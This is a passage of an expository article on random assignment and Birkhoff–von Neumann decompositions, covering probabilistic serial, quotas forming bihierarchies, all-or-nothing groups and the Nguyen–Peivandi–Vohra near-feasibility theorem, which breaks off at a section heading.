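# Birkhoff–von Neumann decompositions for random assignment with groups, and the construction of fair orderings

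## Random assignment and the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem

Random assignment allots indivisible things to people by lottery. These may be goods, such as school seats, dormitory rooms, parking spaces, visas or theatre tickets, or burdens such as jury duty. A designer often begins with a table of probabilities (this student should have a 30 per cent chance of that school) and must then find a lottery over workable assignments that gives everyone exactly those chances. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists when each person takes exactly one place. The guarantee fails for couples, families and groups of friends who need several places together or none. Economists have since worked out how much of it they can recover.

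Objects are assigned at random when they cannot be split and are not sold. If two people have equal claims to one room, any fixed choice between them favours one of them. A lottery treats them equally, at least before the draw, as Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) explain in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*. Selling the room would also decide who gets it, but prices tend to favour the wealthy, and many people object to any market in some goods, such as human organs.

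When n people want a single object, the only fair and efficient solution is a lottery that gives each person an equal chance. The problem is harder with several objects because people rank them differently, the designer has to ask for their rankings, and people may benefit from lying about them.

### Stating a procedure or stating the probabilities

Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra (2014), in *One-Sided Matching with Limited Complementarities*, divide the known rules into those that specify a procedure and those that specify each person's probabilities. The standard procedure is random priority, which many economists call random serial dictatorship. The designer picks one of the n! orders of the n people uniformly at random, and each person in turn takes their favorite remaining object. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a person's report affects only what they take, not when they choose. People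 with identical preferences have identical chances. Once the objects are assigned, no exchange could help one person without hurting another.

Any such lottery produces an assignment matrix, which has a row for each person and a column for each object. Each entry is the probability that the person receives the object. One can instead start from the matrix. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed the best-known rule that does this, probabilistic serial. In this rule, each object is a cake of size one, and everyone starts eating their favourite at the same constant speed. When a cake is gone, its eaters move to the best one that remains. After one unit of time, each person has eaten a total of one cake, and the share they have eaten of each object is their probability of receiving it.

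An example of theirs, which Katta and Sethuraman (2004) set out in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, has four people and four objects. Persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d; persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Under probabilistic serial, 1 and 2 share a while 3 and 4 share b. Both cakes run out at time 1/2, and then 1 and 2 share c while 3 and 4 share d. Random priority leads to different chances:

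| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Persons 1 and 2, probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Persons 3 and 4, random priority | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Persons 3 and 4, probabilistic serial | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The difference comes from the orders in which persons 1 and 2 (or 3 and 4) take the first two turns. Each of these cases has probability 1/6. When 1 and 2 go first, one of them takes a and the other takes b, which 3 and 4 wanted more. That outcome is efficient by itself, but before the draw, person 1 would trade a 1/12 chance of b for person 3's 1/12 chance of a, and person 3 would agree. Under probabilistic serial, everyone has a better chance of getting their favourite, the same chance of getting one of their top two, and no chance of getting their last choice. So all four prefer it, however strongly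 they feel about each object. An assignment matrix is *ordinally efficient* if no other matrix improves on it in this way.

Probabilistic serial always produces an ordinally efficient matrix in which nobody prefers another person's row of chances, but a person can sometimes gain by misreporting. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no ordinally efficient rule can both prevent such gains and treat people with equal preferences equally. This trade-off is still the standard way to compare the two rules, for instance in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026). It matters less in large markets, where the rules converge, as Che and Kojima (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*. Probabilistic serial is also not efficient by every standard. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) contains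 cases in which a different matrix dominates it, with some people twice as likely to end up better off as worse off.

All rules that start from probabilities leave a practical problem behind. Budish, Che and colleagues, in *Implementing Random Assignments*, illustrate it with three people and three objects:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
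| Person 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If each person tosses a separate coin, only two of the eight equally likely results give the three people three different objects. In the other six, two people get the same object and some object goes to nobody. The designer therefore has to correlate the draws, and here a single coin is enough. If it lands heads, persons 1, 2 and 3 get a, b and c respectively; if it lands tails, they get b, c and a. In a larger table, the right correlation is usually hard to see, and it is not obvious that one exists.

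### The theorem

A *doubly stochastic* matrix is a square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column sums to one. The rows sum to one because each person receives exactly one object, and the columns because each object goes to exactly one person. A *permutation matrix* is a doubly stochastic matrix of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row and column, so it describes one definite assignment. The theorem is that every doubly stochastic matrix X is a weighted average of permutation matrices:

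X = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λ_KP_K, where the weights λ are positive and sum to one.

The weights define a lottery that carries out assignment P₁ with probability λ₁, P₂ with probability λ₂, and so on. Such a weighted average is called a *decomposition* of X. Probabilities are *implementable* if some lottery over feasible assignments produces them exactly. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is implementable. If there are more people than objects, the designer adds dummy objects that stand for "nothing" until the table is square.

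Garrett Birkhoff published the theorem in 1946, although Ernst Steinitz in 1894 and Dénes Kőnig in 1916 had equivalent results in other mathematical language. John von Neumann reached it through a game in a 1953 paper. One player picks a square on a checkerboard, and the other guesses its row or column and collects a payoff if the guess is right. Von Neumann showed that solving this game amounts to finding the best assignment of workers to jobs.

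Assigning workers to jobs is an example of a *linear program*, the problem of maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. The solutions of these constraints form a body with flat sides. Its corners are the *extreme points*, the solutions that are not mixtures of other solutions. If the body is bounded, every point in it is a mixture of corners. To prove the theorem, it is therefore enough to show that the extreme points of the set of doubly stochastic matrices are exactly the permutation matrices.

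Dantzig (1952), in *Comments on J. von Neumann's "The Problem of Optimal Assignment"*, gave a short proof of this claim. An n × n table must satisfy 2n equations, one for each row and column. One equation is redundant because the row totals and the column totals have the same sum, so at most 2n − 1 are independent. By a standard fact about linear programs, an extreme point has no more positive entries than there are independent equations, so it has at most 2n − 1. If every row had two or more positive entries, there would be at least 2n, so some row has only one, which must be 1. The other entries in its column must then be 0. Removing that row and column and repeating the argument on the smaller table until nothing is left shows that the extreme point is a permutation.

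The theorem lets a designer choose the table first, by linear programming or by a rule such as probabilistic serial, and construct the lottery afterwards. This is much easier than choosing a lottery directly, because the table has only n² entries, while there are n! definite assignments, far too many to list even for a few dozen people.

### Birkhoff's algorithm

Dantzig's argument shows that a decomposition exists without producing one. Birkhoff's algorithm builds it piece by piece:

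1. Among the positive entries of the table, find a permutation: n entries, one in each row and one in each column.
2. Let λ be the smallest of these n entries. Record the permutation with weight λ.
3. Subtract λ from each of the n entries.
4. If any positive entry remains, return to step 1.

Take this table, in which all nine entries are positive:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
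| Person 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Start with the diagonal, which gives a to person 1, b to person 2 and c to person 3. Its entries are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so the weight is 0.3. After the subtraction the rows read (0.2, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), and every row and column sums to 0.7. Four more rounds finish the job:

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Weight | Left in each row |
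|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | a | c | b | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | b | a | c | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | b | c | a | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | c | a | b | 0.2 | 0 |

Person 1 receives a in rounds 1 and 2, with total probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which matches the table. The same check works for the other eight entries.

As long as positive entries remain, step 1 can find a permutation among them. The entries in any r rows of a doubly stochastic matrix sum to r, and each column sums to only 1, so the positive entries in those rows must occupy at least r columns. This is Hall's condition. By Hall's marriage theorem, each row can therefore be paired with a different column in which it has a positive entry, which gives the permutation that step 1 needs. The subtraction lowers every row and column total by the same λ, so what remains is a scaled-down doubly stochastic matrix, and the argument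 applies again.

The algorithm must also stop, because each round turns at least one positive entry into zero. The last round turns n entries into zero, so there are at most n² − n + 1 rounds. Johnson, Dulmage and Mendelsohn (1960) lowered this limit to (n − 1)² + 1 in *On an Algorithm of G. Birkhoff Concerning Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, and Nishi (1979) gave a purely combinatorial proof in *An Elementary Proof of Johnson-Dulmage-Mendelsohn's Refinement of Birkhoff's Theorem*. Geometry makes the new limit plausible. The body of doubly stochastic matrices has (n − 1)² dimensions, because the upper-left (n − 1) × (n − 1) block and the row and column totals determine the rest of the table. Each new zero confines the remainder to a face of that body with at least one dimension fewer, until only a corner is left. For n = 3 the limit is five, which the example reaches. For 100 people it is 9,802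 assignments, which is a manageable list.

The example did not need five permutations, however. Four can give the same table: (a, c, b) with weight 0.4, (b, a, c) with 0.3, (c, b, a) with 0.2 and (a, b, c) with 0.1. Most tables have many decompositions, as Dufossé, Kaya and colleagues (2018) note in *Further notes on Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition of doubly stochastic matrices*. All of them preserve each person's chances of receiving each object, but they differ in their joint probabilities. For example, persons 1, 2 and 3 receive a, b and c with probability 0.3 in the longer lottery and 0.1 in the shorter one. This difference may matter a good deal to someone who cares what a friend receives, though not to someone who cares only about their own object.

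The theorem also applies when the columns represent something other than objects. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) use columns for positions in a list of search results, so each entry is the probability that a given document appears at a given rank. A permutation matrix is then an ordering, and a decomposition is a lottery over orderings. The designer can decide how often each item should appear near the top, then find a lottery over orderings that produces those frequencies.

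### One single person, two couples and three tickets

In many real lotteries, some applicants do not want a place on their own. Arnosti and Bonet (2022) describe several examples in *Lotteries for Shared Experiences*. The American diversity visa lottery also admits a winner's eligible family members. The Big Sur Marathon in California has a separate draw for groups of 2 to 15 people who want to run only if all of them get in; in 2020, 236 groups won 702 places there. Hikers can request up to six permits for Half Dome in Yosemite, and theatregoers can request two discounted Broadway tickets. Arnosti and Bonet model all of these as lotteries for identical tickets with *all-or-nothing groups*, whose members succeed only if there are enough tickets for all of them and get no value from fewer.

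The classical theorem does not extend to groups, even in a very small case. Suppose one single person and two couples apply for three tickets. Let k be the number of tickets, n the number of people, m the number of groups and s the size of the largest group; here k = 3, n = 5, m = 3 and s = 2. With three tickets for five people, the natural target is a 3/5 chance for everybody. The single person would then use 3/5 of a ticket on average and each couple 6/5, for a total of 3/5 + 6/5 + 6/5 = 3, which is exactly the number available. A lottery with these chances would favour no group and leave no ticket unused.

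No such lottery exists. Two couples need four tickets and there are only three, so at most one couple can win. The two couples' probabilities of winning therefore sum to at most 1 in any lottery, but their target probabilities sum to 3/5 + 3/5 = 6/5. By the same bound, the three groups cannot all have the same chance of winning if that chance is above 1/2. To guarantee that all three tickets are used, the designer must always choose the single person and one of the couples, which gives the single person a ticket every time.

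The theorem does not help here because the matrix records what each person receives, but not what two people receive together. Suppose the matrix has a row for each of the five people, a column for each of the three tickets, and two dummy columns for "no ticket", with 1/5 in every cell. It is doubly stochastic, and each person has a 3/5 chance of a real ticket. One of its decompositions draws three of the five people at random. A given couple is complete in only three of the ten possible sets, so it succeeds with probability 3/10, while the single person succeeds with probability 3/5. In four of the ten sets, the tickets go to the single person and one member of each couple.

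Suppose the designer drops the individual rows and works with one probability per group, x for the single person and y and z for the couples. The constraints are x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3, with each probability between 0 and 1. The point (3/5, 3/5, 3/5) satisfies them, but the region they define has corners that are not definite assignments. One is (0, 1, 1/2), in which one couple wins and the other half wins, and its mirror image is (0, 1/2, 1). The target is a mixture of corners, with weight 3/10 on each of the two outcomes in which the single person and a couple win, and 1/5 on each of the two corners with half a couple, so two fifths of the weight falls on outcomes that nobody can carry out. Mathematicians knew early that having only definite assignments as corners was special to tables with rows and columns. Dantzig already mentions an unpublished result of D. R. Fulkerson that assignment problems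 with more than two indices can have extreme points that are not permutations.

In this literature, "group constraint" can also mean a limit on how many members of a category are assigned, as when a school must balance its intake between categories of pupils. New York City's Educational Option programmes, for example, reserve 16 per cent of their seats for pupils who read above grade level, 68 per cent for those at grade level and 16 per cent for those below. Budish and colleagues express such rules as *quotas*, upper or lower limits on the number of assignments within a listed set of agent–object pairs. The pupils in a category still apply individually, and it makes no difference to any of them which others get in. A quota also permits every whole number between its lower and upper limits, so it cannot express the requirement that a couple receive 0 or 2 tickets but not 1.

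The theorem still holds exactly with quotas on categories, provided that the quotas nest in a suitable way. With all-or-nothing groups, it holds only approximately. Nguyen and colleagues keep the target probabilities but let the number of tickets handed out exceed the supply by at most s − 1, which is one extra ticket for two couples and a single person.

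## Exact decompositions when quotas are nested

The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem deals with limits on whole rows and columns of a table. Budish and colleagues allow a quota on any set of agent–object pairs. In a table of pupils and schools, such a set might be one school's column, the girls' entries in that column, or the columns of two programmes that share a building. Each quota has whole-number lower and upper limits. The table's entries can be probabilities, expected quantities above one, or negative quantities for an agent who has to supply an object.

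If every outcome of a lottery respects a quota, so does the average. The designer needs the converse, that any table respecting the quotas is the average of some lottery whose outcomes all respect them. Whether this holds depends on how the quota sets overlap. A *hierarchy* is a collection of sets in which any two are nested or disjoint, and a *bihierarchy* is a collection that splits into two hierarchies. Budish and colleagues show that when the quota sets form a bihierarchy, every table that satisfies the quotas is implementable, whatever the limits are. The classical theorem is a special case, because the rows are disjoint from one another and so are the columns. A school authority can therefore decide which categories to regulate before it knows how many places each school has or which schools the pupils prefer.

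### A quota within a capacity

In an example of theirs, four pupils each need a place at one of three schools. School A has two places, and B and C have one each. Pupils 1 and 2 belong to the same category, and A must admit exactly one of them. The designer has settled on these chances:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pupil 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pupil 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
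| Pupil 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The rows form one hierarchy. The columns and the category quota form the other. The category quota covers the top two cells of column A, so it lies inside that column. The table satisfies every quota. Column A sums to 2, its top two cells sum to 1, and the other columns and all the rows each sum to 1. The following lottery produces this table.

| Probability | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 | Pupil 4 |
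|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | B | A | C |
| 0.3 | C | A | A | B |
| 0.2 | B | A | C | A |

School A takes exactly one of pupils 1 and 2 in all three outcomes. A decomposition that ignored the category could, for example, assign both of them to A with probability 0.2, with pupil 3 at C and pupil 4 at B. The probability that neither goes to A would then also have to be 0.2, to keep the average at one.

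Nesting can go several levels deep. For example, a school can cap admissions at 50 pupils from each of two districts and at 80 from the two together. Quotas can also span columns. If two programmes share a building, each can have its own quota alongside a combined quota for the building, so enrolment can shift between the programmes with demand.

### Why every corner is a whole-number assignment

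The proof starts from a table X that satisfies the quotas. For each quota set, it replaces the limits with the whole numbers just below and just above X's total on that set; a total that is already whole stays fixed. The new limits define a bounded body that contains X, so X is a mixture of the body's corners. The remaining step is to show that every corner has only whole-number entries.

At a corner, enough of the limits hold with equality to determine every entry. The coefficients in these equations come from a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each agent–object pair, a column for each quota set, and a 1 wherever the pair belongs to the set. By Cramer's rule, each entry is a whole number divided by the determinant of a square submatrix of this matrix, so the entries are whole numbers if that determinant is 1 or −1. A matrix is *totally unimodular* if every square submatrix has determinant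 0, 1 or −1. Hoffman and Kruskal proved in 1956 that this property makes every entry a whole number at every corner.

*Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2012) uses a colouring test that Ghouila-Houri published in 1962 to show that a bihierarchy has the property. For every selection of the quota sets, it must be possible to colour each set red or blue so that, for every agent–object pair, the numbers of red and blue sets containing it differ by at most one.

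We can colour the sets in each hierarchy alternately blue and red, layer by layer from the outside in, starting with blue in one hierarchy and red in the other. Within a hierarchy, the sets that contain a given pair form a nested chain, so their colours alternate. The chain therefore has as many blue sets as red or one more in the first hierarchy, and as many or one fewer in the second. Across both hierarchies, the numbers of blue and red sets containing the pair differ by at most one. Jack Edmonds had already shown in 1970 that bihierarchies are totally unimodular, as the four economists learned after circulating a draft.

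The proof establishes a stronger result than the theorem states. In every outcome, the total on each listed set is X's total rounded up or down to a neighbouring whole number, even if the quota is much looser. Suppose two baseball leagues have nine teams each, and every team must play 15 games against the other league. Equal treatment means an average of 15/9, or about 1.67, games against each opponent. The theorem gives a lottery over fixture lists with this average, in which each pair of opponents meets once or twice. If the designer also lists each team's three strongest, three middling and three weakest opponents as sets, every team plays exactly five games against each group, because 3 × 15/9 = 5.

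A designer can thus add quotas that no rule requires, to make the outcomes more even. Suppose two people divide four objects, a, b, c and d, which both rank in that order, and each has a half chance of each object. One lottery with these chances flips a coin to decide who gets a and b and who gets c and d. In *Implementing Random Assignments*, Budish and colleagues prevent this by adding quotas on each person's favourite object, top two, top three and so on. These sets are nested inside the person's row, so the collection remains a bihierarchy. Each person now gets exactly one of a and b.

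More generally, if a person values a set of objects at the sum of their individual values, no two outcomes of such a lottery differ for that person by more than the value of one object. The number of objects the person receives from any top stretch of their list differs by at most one between two outcomes. So, going down the list from best to worst, each gain after the first follows the loss of an object at least as valuable, and the net gain cannot exceed the value of the best object. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) extends this guarantee to people with unequal entitlements. Quotas on the initial stretches of an ordering can balance it in the same way.

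### Drawing an outcome by rounding step by step

Birkhoff's algorithm removes one complete assignment at a time. Budish and colleagues instead round the table gradually, drawing a random number at each step. They treat the entries as flows through a network of pipes. The flow for each cell of the school table runs from a source through the junction for its row, then the cell itself, then the junctions for the column-side sets that contain it, from smallest to largest, and ends at a sink. At each junction between source and sink, the inflow equals the outflow.

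1. Start with any pipe that carries a fractional flow. The junction at its end must have another fractional pipe, or inflow and outflow could not match. Continue from pipe to pipe until the path closes into a loop.
2. Go round the loop, raising the flow in the pipes that point forwards and lowering it in those that point backwards, until some flow reaches a whole number. Call the size of this change α.
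3. From the original table, make the opposite change until some flow reaches a whole number. Call its size β.
4. Keep the table from step 2 with probability β/(α + β) and the one from step 3 with probability α/(α + β). On average, nothing has changed.
5. Repeat until every entry is whole.

In the school example, one loop shifts probability from pupil 4 to pupil 3 at A, from pupil 1 to pupil 4 at B, and from pupil 3 to pupil 1 at C. The shift can be at most 0.2 in this direction and 0.3 in reverse, so the two resulting tables have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

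| | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) | A (0.4) | B (0.4) | C (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pupil 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pupil 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pupil 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the draw selects the table on the left, only two fractional pipes meet at the junction for the category quota, the ones for pupils 1 and 2 at A, because the pipe from there to column A already carries a whole unit. Any loop through the junction therefore raises one of these pupils' chances at A and lowers the other's by the same amount, which keeps the quota intact. A fair coin then assigns pupils 1, 2 and 4 either to A, B and C or to C, A and B, respectively. If the draw selects the table on the right, one fair coin decides which of pupils 1 and 2 goes to A and which to B, and a second does the same for pupils 3 and 4 with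 A and C.

This lottery has five possible outcomes instead of three, but the designer doesn't have to list them because each draw follows only one branch. Every step makes at least one more flow whole, so there are at most as many steps as there were fractional flows, and the total work grows at most with the square of that number. The method also works without agents and objects. *Federated Assemblies* (2024) uses it to round a plain list of probabilities subject to a bihierarchy of sets.

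### Probabilistic serial with quotas

Once a designer can implement tables with quotas, rules that start from probabilities can take quotas into account. Budish and colleagues adapt probabilistic serial, in which people eat shares of their favourite objects at equal speed. In their version, a school is available to a pupil only while every quota that covers that pupil and school has room left.

Suppose school A has two places but may take at most one of pupils 1, 2 and 3, and school B has one place. Pupils 1 and 2 prefer A to B, while 3 and 4 prefer B to A. After half a unit of time, pupils 1 and 2 have filled the quota at A, and 3 and 4 have used up B. Only pupil 4 can continue eating, now from A. Pupils 1 and 2 each end up with a half chance of A, pupil 3 with a half chance of B, and pupil 4 with a half chance of each school.

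One place at A stays empty half the time, although three pupils want it. Given these chances, the quota makes this unavoidable, and no other table within the quotas would make some pupils better off without making others worse off. Pupils 1, 2 and 3 would all prefer pupil 4's chances, but no pupil envies another who faces the same quotas. The rule handles only upper limits, so an authority that wants a minimum number of poor pupils at a popular school has to set a maximum for rich ones instead.

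### Where quotas overlap

Let x, y and z be three cells of a table, and suppose that a separate quota allows at most one cell from each pair. Setting each cell to 1/2 satisfies all three quotas and gives a total of 3/2. Any definite assignment can include only one of the three cells, so no lottery has an average total above 1. The quotas fail the colouring test because, with two colours for three sets, two of the sets must share a colour, and the cell they have in common is then in two sets of that colour and none of the other. The 3 × 3 matrix of zeros and ones that records which cells each quota covers has determinant 2, and solving for the cell values involves dividing by this determinant, which produces the halves.

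Some collections that are not bihierarchies also allow exact decompositions. Suppose that exactly one cell must be chosen from each of the sets {x, y}, {x, z} and {x, w}. Every two of these sets overlap without nesting, so they do not split into two hierarchies. Any table that satisfies the quotas gives y, z and w the same probability, one minus that of x, so a single draw between "x alone" and "y, z and w together" implements it. The 2009 working paper by Budish and colleagues covers such cases with the result that decompositions exist if swapping the roles of cells and sets turns the collection into a bihierarchy. This holds because transposing a matrix leaves the determinants of its square submatrices unchanged.

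The proof of necessity therefore covers only collections that include every row and every column, as is natural when each person and each object has its own limit. If such a collection is not a bihierarchy, then for some choice of whole-number limits there is a table that satisfies them but that no lottery can implement. Other tables that satisfy the same limits may still be implementable.

The proof uses a closed chain of an odd number of quota sets, in which each set shares a cell with the next. Putting 1/2 in each shared cell and 0 elsewhere makes every set in the chain sum to 1. In a definite assignment with the same sums, the shared cells would have to alternate between 0 and 1 around the chain, which is impossible with an odd number of cells. Overlapping categories at one school are enough to create a chain of five sets. Suppose school A has two places but may admit at most one girl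 and at most one local pupil, and school B has one place. Ann is a girl from elsewhere, Bea is a local girl and Carl is a local boy.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bea | 1/2 | 0 |
| Carl | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two girls' chances of a place at A sum to 1, as do the two local pupils' chances. Since A may never admit more than one girl or more than one local pupil, it must admit exactly one of each in every outcome. For the same reason, Ann and Carl must always get a place and B must always be full. If A admits Bea, it can admit neither Ann nor Carl, so both need the single place at B, which is impossible. If A does not admit Bea, it must admit both Ann and Carl, and B stays empty although it must be full. The two categories alone would not rule out a decomposition, since each could belong to a different hierarchy. But the pupils' rows already take up one hierarchy, so both categories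 have to fit into the other.

### Allowing small violations

Schools want to balance several characteristics at once, such as sex and income. One way to allow this is to let some quotas be exceeded slightly. Budish and colleagues give the example of a school with ceilings of 60 white pupils and 55 boys. Its expected intake is 40.5 white boys, 14.5 black boys and 19.5 white girls, which meets both ceilings exactly. If the designer lists the sets "white boys", "white girls" and "boys" but not "white pupils", the sets are nested or disjoint and the theorem applies. The school may then receive 41 white boys, 14 black boys and 20 white girls, which is one white pupil too many. With a single overlap, the excess is never more than one, and a school that cannot accept it can plan for 59 white pupils.

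The possible error is larger when many categories overlap. *Assignment Mechanisms under Distributional Constraints* (2018) classifies pupils by type and gives a version of probabilistic serial whose lottery breaks no quota by more than the number of types. This error is small for a large school with few types, but it could be larger than a quota of two or three places.

Akbarpour and Nikzad (2020), in *Approximate Random Allocation Mechanisms*, ask the designer to separate hard constraints from goals. Under conditions they describe as weak, any table that satisfies both is the average of a lottery whose outcomes all meet the hard constraints exactly and the goals approximately. For Ann, Bea and Carl, the designer could treat the places at each school as hard constraints and the category quotas as goals. A fair coin flip then reproduces the table. On heads, Ann and Bea go to A and Carl goes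 to B. On tails, Carl goes to A, Ann goes to B and Bea gets no place. School A has one girl too many on heads, but every other limit holds. The goals can also be people's realised utilities, which Akbarpour and Nikzad use to improve the realised outcomes of random serial dictatorship and other familiar rules. Their approach covers far more constraints than the exact theorem, but it offers little to a designer whose overlapping quotas are all legal requirements.

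### Schools that care about combinations

An implementable table may not determine how good the lottery is for a school. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (Imamura and Kawase, 2026) describes a school with two seats and three applicants, a, b and c, where a and b are of the same type. The school wants both types in its class. One lottery admits either a and c together or b alone, with equal probability. Another admits either a and b together or c alone, also with equal probability. Each applicant has a half chance of admission in both lotteries, but the school prefers the first because only that one can give it a class with both types.

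Imamura and Kawase rate an agent's row or column of chances by the highest expected utility that any lottery with those chances could give that agent. Different agents might do best under different lotteries, but the market can run only one. They prove that a single lottery can give every agent its highest expected utility at once if all valuations are M♮-concave. A valuation is M♮-concave if, for any two bundles and any object that one contains more of than the other, a unit of that object can be moved to the other bundle, perhaps in exchange for another unit, without lowering the sum of the two bundles' values. The condition makes objects substitutes for one another, and it allows for common school policies such as quotas and reserved places for particular types of students.

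For each agent, the proof uses a linear function that is never below the agent's valuation and equals it at the bundles an optimal lottery can use. Any lottery over those bundles with the right average is best for that agent. M♮-concavity gives these sets of bundles a structure to which an intersection theorem of Edmonds and Frank applies. This theorem, which generalises Birkhoff–von Neumann, gives a lottery that suits both sides of the market. The result being proved assumes that the designer knows how strongly agents prefer one bundle to another. Rankings alone may not be enough, because in one of the paper's examples no single lottery is best under all the valuations that fit the same rankings.

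An all-or-nothing couple violates the condition. Suppose the couple values two tickets at 1 and fewer than two at 0. A bundle of two tickets and an empty bundle have a total value of 1. Moving one ticket from the first bundle to the second leaves one ticket in each, with a total value of 0.

### Why all-or-nothing groups do not fit

Groups cause the same problem for quotas. A quota adds up the entries of a set, counting each once, so its coefficients can only be 0 or 1. But in the capacity constraint for the single person and two couples, x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3, each couple has coefficient 2. That coefficient is a one-by-one submatrix with determinant 2, and dividing by it produces the corners with half a couple.

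Giving each partner a separate row does not help, because the designer would then have to require that both partners win or neither does. One partner's entry minus the other's would always have to be zero. This constraint has a coefficient of −1, so it is not a quota either. Together with a limit on the number of tickets, it again produces a determinant of 2 or −2.

If all groups have the same size, the designer can bundle the tickets into packs of that size and treat each group as one person. If sizes differ, the designer can try to replace the capacity limit with ordinary quotas. For the single person and two couples, the quotas x ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1 are equivalent to the capacity limit, because the only combinations that don't fit are those with both couples. The quotas apply to disjoint sets, so by the theorem a lottery can achieve exactly the probabilities that satisfy them. The target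 of 3/5 for everyone is therefore impossible, because y + z would be 6/5.

In larger cases, even the replacement quotas overlap. Suppose a party of three, two couples and a single person apply for four tickets. There are too few tickets for the party and either couple, or for both couples and the single person. This gives three sets whose groups cannot all win, and every two of these sets overlap without nesting.

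Auctions for bundles have the same problem. For instance, an airline may want a landing slot only if it also gets a take-off slot. In *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) train neural networks to choose probabilities for such bundles, then approximate those probabilities with a lottery over workable schedules and measure the error. Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra bound the error in advance for bundles of limited size.

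## The Nguyen–Peivandi–Vohra theorem for groups and bundles

An assignment matrix with a column for each object does not record which objects an agent receives together. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a column for each *bundle*, a set of objects that an agent receives as a whole. Each entry is the probability that the agent receives that bundle, and each row sums to one because every agent receives exactly one bundle, which may be empty. A couple who want two theatre tickets or none have positive entries in at most two columns, "two tickets" and "nothing". A student choosing courses may have a positive entry for every possible timetable.

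Such a table *respects supply on average* if the expected number of copies of each object handed out is at most the number available. This condition does not guarantee that the table is implementable. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment*, give the example of two students and two single rooms, A and B, over four years. A fair coin decides which room the first student keeps for all four years. The second student changes rooms every year and is equally likely to start in A or in B. On average, each room has one occupant in every year. But however the designer correlates the two draws, both students end up in the same room in two of the four years, because the second student spends two years in each room.

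### What the theorem guarantees

Let the size of a bundle be the number of items in it, counting copies, and let s be the size of the largest bundle any agent can receive. By the theorem, for every table of probabilities over bundles that respects supply on average, there is a lottery over definite assignments that gives every agent exactly those probabilities and never hands out more than s − 1 copies of any object beyond its supply. An assignment is *near-feasible* if it exceeds no capacity by more than a small amount fixed in advance.

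In symbols, let x_i(B) be the probability that agent i receives bundle B, let B_j be the number of copies of object j in B, and let c_j be the supply of j. The table has to satisfy

Σ_B x_i(B) = 1 for every agent i, and

Σ_i Σ_B B_j x_i(B) ≤ c_j for every object j.

In every outcome of the lottery, each entry is 0 or 1, the first condition holds exactly, and the second holds with c_j + s − 1 in place of c_j. Only the supply limits can be exceeded, so an outcome may require an extra ticket, but no couple receives just one.

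The working paper of March 2014 merged a paper by Peivandi with one by Nguyen and Vohra. *Assignment problems with complementarities* (Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra, 2016), the final version, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Economists call objects complements when they are worth more together than apart.

If s = 1, every bundle is a single object or nothing, and the margin s − 1 is zero. With n people, n objects with one copy each, and a doubly stochastic table, every outcome then gives each person a different object. Each outcome is therefore a permutation, and the result is the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem.

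Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, point out that the margin is tight and does not depend on the size of the market. For example, suppose two parties of 15 apply for 16 tickets, and each is to have a chance of 8/15. The average number of tickets used is 16. But the two chances sum to 16/15, so both parties must win together at least one time in fifteen. They then need 30 tickets, which exceeds the supply by 14, or s − 1. Two parties of any size s with s + 1 tickets between them also produce an excess of s − 1. For couples and single people, one extra ticket is always enough, whatever the size of the theatre.

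The size limit applies only to items that an agent values jointly, so an agent may want many objects and still fit the theorem. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of radio spectrum. Neighbouring frequency bands can interfere, so the value of one may depend on who holds the next, but the values of distant bands add up. The designer can then divide the spectrum into small blocks and treat each operator as a separate agent in each block, with s as the size of the largest block.

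### The proof for a single kind of ticket

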